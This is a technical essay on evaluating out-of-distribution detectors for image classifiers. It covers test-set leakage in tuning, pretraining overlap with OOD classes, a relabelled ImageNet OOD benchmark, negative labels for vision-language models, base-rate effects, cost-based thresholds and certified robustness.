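Choosing a detector's settings on the test outliers makes its results too optimistic, as with *OpenGAN*. OpenOOD v1.5 prevents this by tuning on outliers from separate classes. *OpenGAN*, which uses outliers to choose among its saved checkpoints, did badly under that rule, with an AUROC of 53.7% on near-OOD sets and 54.6% on far-OOD sets when CIFAR-10 was the task. Its original tests used other datasets and networks, so we can't attribute the whole drop to stricter tuning, but a method that depends on choosing the right checkpoint could do much worse when it can't use the test outliers to choose.

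Some information about the test data can still leak into tuning. For ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5 takes both its tuning outliers and one of its far-OOD test sets from OpenImage-O. The classes differ, but the photographs come from the same collection, so tuning could favour a score that responds to that collection's style.

### A known class used as the OOD class

An AUROC far below 0.5 can indicate a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector tested on scanned office documents. Memos were the OOD class, but the model had trained on memos and the detector had been fitted on documents that included them, so it correctly scored them as known. That alone would lower the AUROC only to about 0.5, so the memos must have scored as more typical than the average known document.

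Balachandran then deleted the memos, trained the model again and refitted the detectors.

| Method | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| The audited detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| kNN | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier trained to separate memos from the rest | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The last row is an oracle like the one Li and colleagues used. With labels, an oracle can almost perfectly separate a class that the model has learned to name, even when no ordinary detector can find it. Balachandran proposes treating an oracle AUROC near 1 as a warning sign of a leak when the best ordinary detector stays below 0.65. In controlled tests on image classifiers, this rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and 1 of 32 clean cases.

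Among 24 common pairs of datasets, the rule flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD. That pair is hard, but it doesn't have the kind of leak the rule is meant to detect. A warning is therefore a reason to check the training data rather than proof of a leak. The rule comes from one researcher's preprint.

### Is it fair if pretraining covered the OOD classes?

The foxes in DINOv3's pretraining data are a different case from the memos. The owner fits the detector only on cats and dogs, so it can still distinguish foxes from them, and features that represent foxes should help. Researchers treat this advantage differently. Vaze and colleagues flagged a transformer whose pretraining had included some of the supposedly unseen classes. Zhang and colleagues normally require classifiers to train on ID images alone, but make an exception for CLIP and DINOv2.

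The argument for counting knowledge from pretraining is that the task's labels decide what is OOD, whatever the pretraining data contained. The classifier's owner will use the pretrained model as it is, and most unknown uploads will show ordinary things such as foxes, cars and furniture. A test that excluded every object seen in pretraining would leave out most of what the detector has to reject. It would also be hard to build, because possibly nobody outside the company that trained the model knows what its web-scale dataset contains.

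People also use these tests to predict how detectors will handle things nobody foresaw, which is a reason to exclude overlap between the pretraining data and the OOD test classes. A hospital, for example, may want to know how its classifier will treat a kind of lesion that no one has described yet. If pretraining covered all the test classes, a good result is weak evidence about that lesion. Overlap also confuses comparisons between detectors, since one may score higher only because its feature extractor had learned the names of the OOD classes.

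Evidence is mixed on how much it helps detection when the pretraining labels include the OOD classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped most on the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K also contains, and found no substantial difference. Miyai and colleagues found that the lead of label-trained features over SwAV features nearly disappeared when the OOD classes were not among the pretraining labels. Both results could be right, because Bitterwolf and colleagues tested networks fine-tuned on a thousand classes, while Miyai and colleagues used small probes on frozen features.

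Overlap with the pretraining classes doesn't guarantee successful detection either. A transformer with ImageNet-21K's labels classified 92% of the fur seal images correctly, but the detector built on a transformer with the same kind of pretraining accepted 98% of them as in-distribution.

The fair rule depends on the claim. An estimate of how a system will perform at a particular site should count everything the model has learned. To claim that a new score is better than an old one, researchers should compare both on the same pretrained model. A claim about unforeseen concepts needs OOD classes that are newer than the pretraining data, much as Fort and colleagues split bacteria by date of discovery. In every case, the model should not have been trained on the test photographs themselves, because it may have memorised them.

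### OOD images inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues found that some of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set belong to none of the thousand classes, which makes them OOD images with the same origin as the in-distribution ones. A project called ReImageNet relabelled the whole set and left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these 2,597 images.

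1. Gather evidence on each image: its original label, a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, reverse image searches, the classes that a vision-language model finds most similar, and the classes that people often confuse with the original label.
2. Have two trained annotators judge the image independently as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call it OOD, they must name what it shows and find no known class anywhere in it.
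3. If they disagree, review the image together with a third annotator, and mark it ambiguous unless all three agree.

This produced 655 OOD images of 522 different things. Another 962 images showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. About 55% of the OOD images show close relatives of their original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a black-footed cat labelled "lynx". Others show things more loosely related to the label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

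The ID images were the 48,365 validation images that were neither OOD nor ambiguous. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 classifiers with 21 scores each. For each of five classifiers, the table shows the lowest FPR95 from any score. Accuracy uses the corrected labels.

| Classifier | Accuracy | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9% | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
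| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 89.3% | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| Linear probe on DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 89.1% | 29.3% | 40.7% | 68.7% |
| EVA02-L, fine-tuned | 91.5% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| Linear probe on DINOv3-7B | 90.1% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

The best result is an FPR95 of 64.4%, from a probe on frozen features from a 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model. That result used relative Mahalanobis distance on normalised features, and FPR95 depends heavily on the choice of score. MSP gave 80.2%, kNN 84.0% and ordinary Mahalanobis distance 93.0%.

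With only 655 images, each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so DINOv3's lead over EVA02-L is weak evidence that it is better. Choosing the best of 21 scores on the test images also makes every classifier look slightly better than it is. If all 21 scores were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 3.5 points better than it is. Errors on the same images are correlated, so the real effect is smaller.

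These images are hard partly because they come from the same collection as the known ones, so style offers few clues. The original ImageNet annotators also mistook each one for a member of a known class. ImageNet's training images went through the same process, which probably adds to the difficulty. If some tayras in the training set are labeled "weasel", a detector fitted to those images is trained to treat tayras as weasels.

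Fi-ImageNet-1k therefore tests detectors on the most confusable unknown images, and typical uploads should be easier. The same DINOv3 probe accepted only 1.4% of the iNaturalist plants.

### Missing words

When given only the names of the known classes, eight vision-language models did worse than the best classifiers. CLIP ViT-B/16 had an FPR95 of 87.0% with the best of seven scores, and SigLIP 2, a newer and larger model, had 71.8%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then added negative labels from several sources.

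| Negative labels | Average FPR95, eight models | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet, chosen by NegLabel | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 500 outlier categories from a language model (EOE) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| 20 look-alikes for each known class, from GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| WordNet words and look-alikes together | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The true names of the OOD images | 13.8% | 6.0% |

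Asking GPT-5.4 for look-alikes one class at a time produced about 19,600 labels and the largest improvement that a user could obtain in practice. With these labels, SigLIP 2 also beat the DINOv3 probe by 13 points. NegLabel favors words distant from the class names, which hurts it here because detecting a tayra requires a word close to "weasel". The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of the look-alikes, since GPT-5.4 also wrote the descriptions that the annotators saw when they named the images.

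The order reverses on distant images. For iNaturalist plants, WordNet words gave an average FPR95 of 1.2%, and the look-alikes gave 40.4%. Using both gave the best average over thirteen other OOD sets, 46.8%, but WordNet alone was close at 47.2%. Using both is probably the best choice when you don't know what kind of unknown input to expect.

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models represent the images well enough and that the vocabulary limits detection. This is mostly convincing, but the true names have two advantages: they cover every OOD image, and there are only 522 of them, so few known images match one by accident. A longer list covers more OOD images but also matches more known ones. When the researchers merged ten rounds of look-alikes, about 74 for each class, the average FPR95 rose to 60.9%.

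### From error rates to daily use

Suppose a site receives 10,000 images, 5% of them OOD and as hard as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k. It uses the DINOv3 probe with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| OOD | 322 | 178 | 500 |
| Total | 9,347 | 653 | 10,000 |

Only 178 of the 653 rejections are correct, or 27%. Among the accepted images, the share of OOD ones falls from 5% to 3.4%.

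A better detector helps less than one might expect. If π is the share of OOD inputs and F is the FPR95, the share of rejections that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of OOD inputs | F = 64.4% | F = 18.1%, as on NINCO | F = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 14% | 17% |
| 5% | 27% | 46% | 51% |
| 20% | 64% | 80% | 83% |

When 5% of inputs are OOD, even a detector that catches every OOD input is wrong in about half its rejections at the FPR95 threshold. That threshold rejects 5% of ID images, so out of 10,000 inputs the detector rejects 475 ID images along with the 500 OOD ones. The 95% in FPR95 is a convention for comparing detectors and isn't chosen to suit any particular site.

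### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should depend on what each error costs. Let a be the cost of rejecting an ID input, such as a minute of a reviewer's time, and b the cost of accepting an OOD one. If a threshold rejects a share R of ID inputs and accepts a share A of OOD inputs, the average cost per input is

$$C = (1-\pi)\,a\,R + \pi\,b\,A$$

The owner can compute C for several thresholds and choose the one that gives the lowest C. A small example uses the ten photographs from the first section, with a = 1 and 5% of inputs OOD. The last three columns show the cost per thousand inputs.

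| Reject if energy is below | ID rejected | OOD accepted | b = 5 | b = 20 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 4 | **125** | 500 | 2,500 |
| 3.5 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 221 | **408** | 1,408 |
| 5.3 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 633 | 633 | **633** |

If mislabelling a fox is only a nuisance, the owner should reject just the aeroplanes. But if it is a hundred times as bad as wrongly rejecting a pet, the threshold that rejects two thirds of the pets does the least total harm of the three thresholds.

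If the detector outputs a reliable probability that an input is OOD, the rule is simpler. Accepting an input with probability p of being OOD costs pb on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p)a, so the owner should reject when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If accepting an OOD input is five times as harmful as rejecting an in-distribution one, the detector should reject any input with more than a one-in-six chance of being OOD. Energy scores and distances don't give this probability directly, and converting them into it requires labelled examples of both in-distribution and OOD inputs.

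The same calculation shows when a detector is worth using. In the example with 10,000 images, the detector wrongly rejects 475 ID images and stops 178 OOD ones, so using it is better than accepting every image only if b is more than 2.7 times a. If b is more than 28 times a, rejecting every image is better than using the detector at this threshold.

The owner can estimate R from held-out images of cats and dogs, but A depends on which unknown inputs arrive. If no OOD examples are available, the owner could set an initial threshold based on how many rejections reviewers can handle, then label a random sample of both accepted and rejected uploads and adjust the threshold. R needs checking too, because detectors respond to image style. A new phone camera could push the share of rejected pets well above 5% even if the threshold stays the same.

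### Unknown inputs or wrong answers?

Some researchers argue that a monitor should catch wrong predictions rather than OOD inputs as such. Labeling a dark photograph of a cat "dog" is no more useful to the user than labeling a fox "dog". Yang and colleagues call this task failure detection, and they count every OOD input and every misclassified ID input as a failure.

The best score can depend on the task. In separating ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had a slightly higher AUROC than MSP, 80.5% against 79.8%. For failure detection on the same images, MSP did better, 86.9% against 84.1%, and none of the other seven scores beat it either. The two scores ranked the OOD images almost identically. The maximum logit did slightly better at OOD detection because it gave higher scores to misclassified ID images, which made it worse at failure detection.

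In the base-rate example, the DINOv3 probe would mislabel about 940 of the 9,500 ID images at 90.1% accuracy, nearly twice the number of OOD images. Some of the 475 ID images it rejects are probably among those 940, and rejecting them would prevent errors. The 27% therefore understates how often a rejection is useful.

Two of the ideal scores discussed under outlier exposure fit these tasks. A site deciding whether to show a label needs s₂, the probability that the classifier's answer is correct. A team looking for foxes to add a "fox" class needs s₁, the probability that an input is known, because s₂ would also flag many badly lit photos of cats.

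Failure detection has a drawback as a benchmark because the correct decision on an image depends on the classifier. If a new classifier labels the dark cat correctly, the monitor should accept a picture that it previously had to reject. Research groups with different classifiers are therefore solving different problems, and their AUROCs aren't directly comparable.

### Deliberately altered inputs

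All these error rates are for inputs that nobody designed to mislead the detector. An attacker can alter an input so that the detector accepts something it should reject, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues, citing work by Inkawhich and colleagues, warn that a detector gives attackers one more component to target and that attacks can easily defeat existing methods. A high AUROC on ordinary photographs is not evidence that a detector can resist these attacks. Zhang and colleagues also warn of a privacy risk in methods such as kNN, which keep features of the training images.

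Most developers test a defence against known attacks, but passing shows only that it withstood those attacks. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that covers every change to the input below a certain size. If the score can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and an input's score is m below the threshold, the detector will reject every version of that input that differs from it by less than m/L. With m = 2 and L = 4, the proof covers all changes smaller than 0.5.

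The proof doesn't cover larger changes, or changes such as a slight rotation that look small to a person but are large by the chosen measure. It also doesn't show that the detector was right about the original input. If the detector wrongly accepts an unaltered picture of a fox, a certificate can only guarantee that it will also accept slightly altered versions of that picture.
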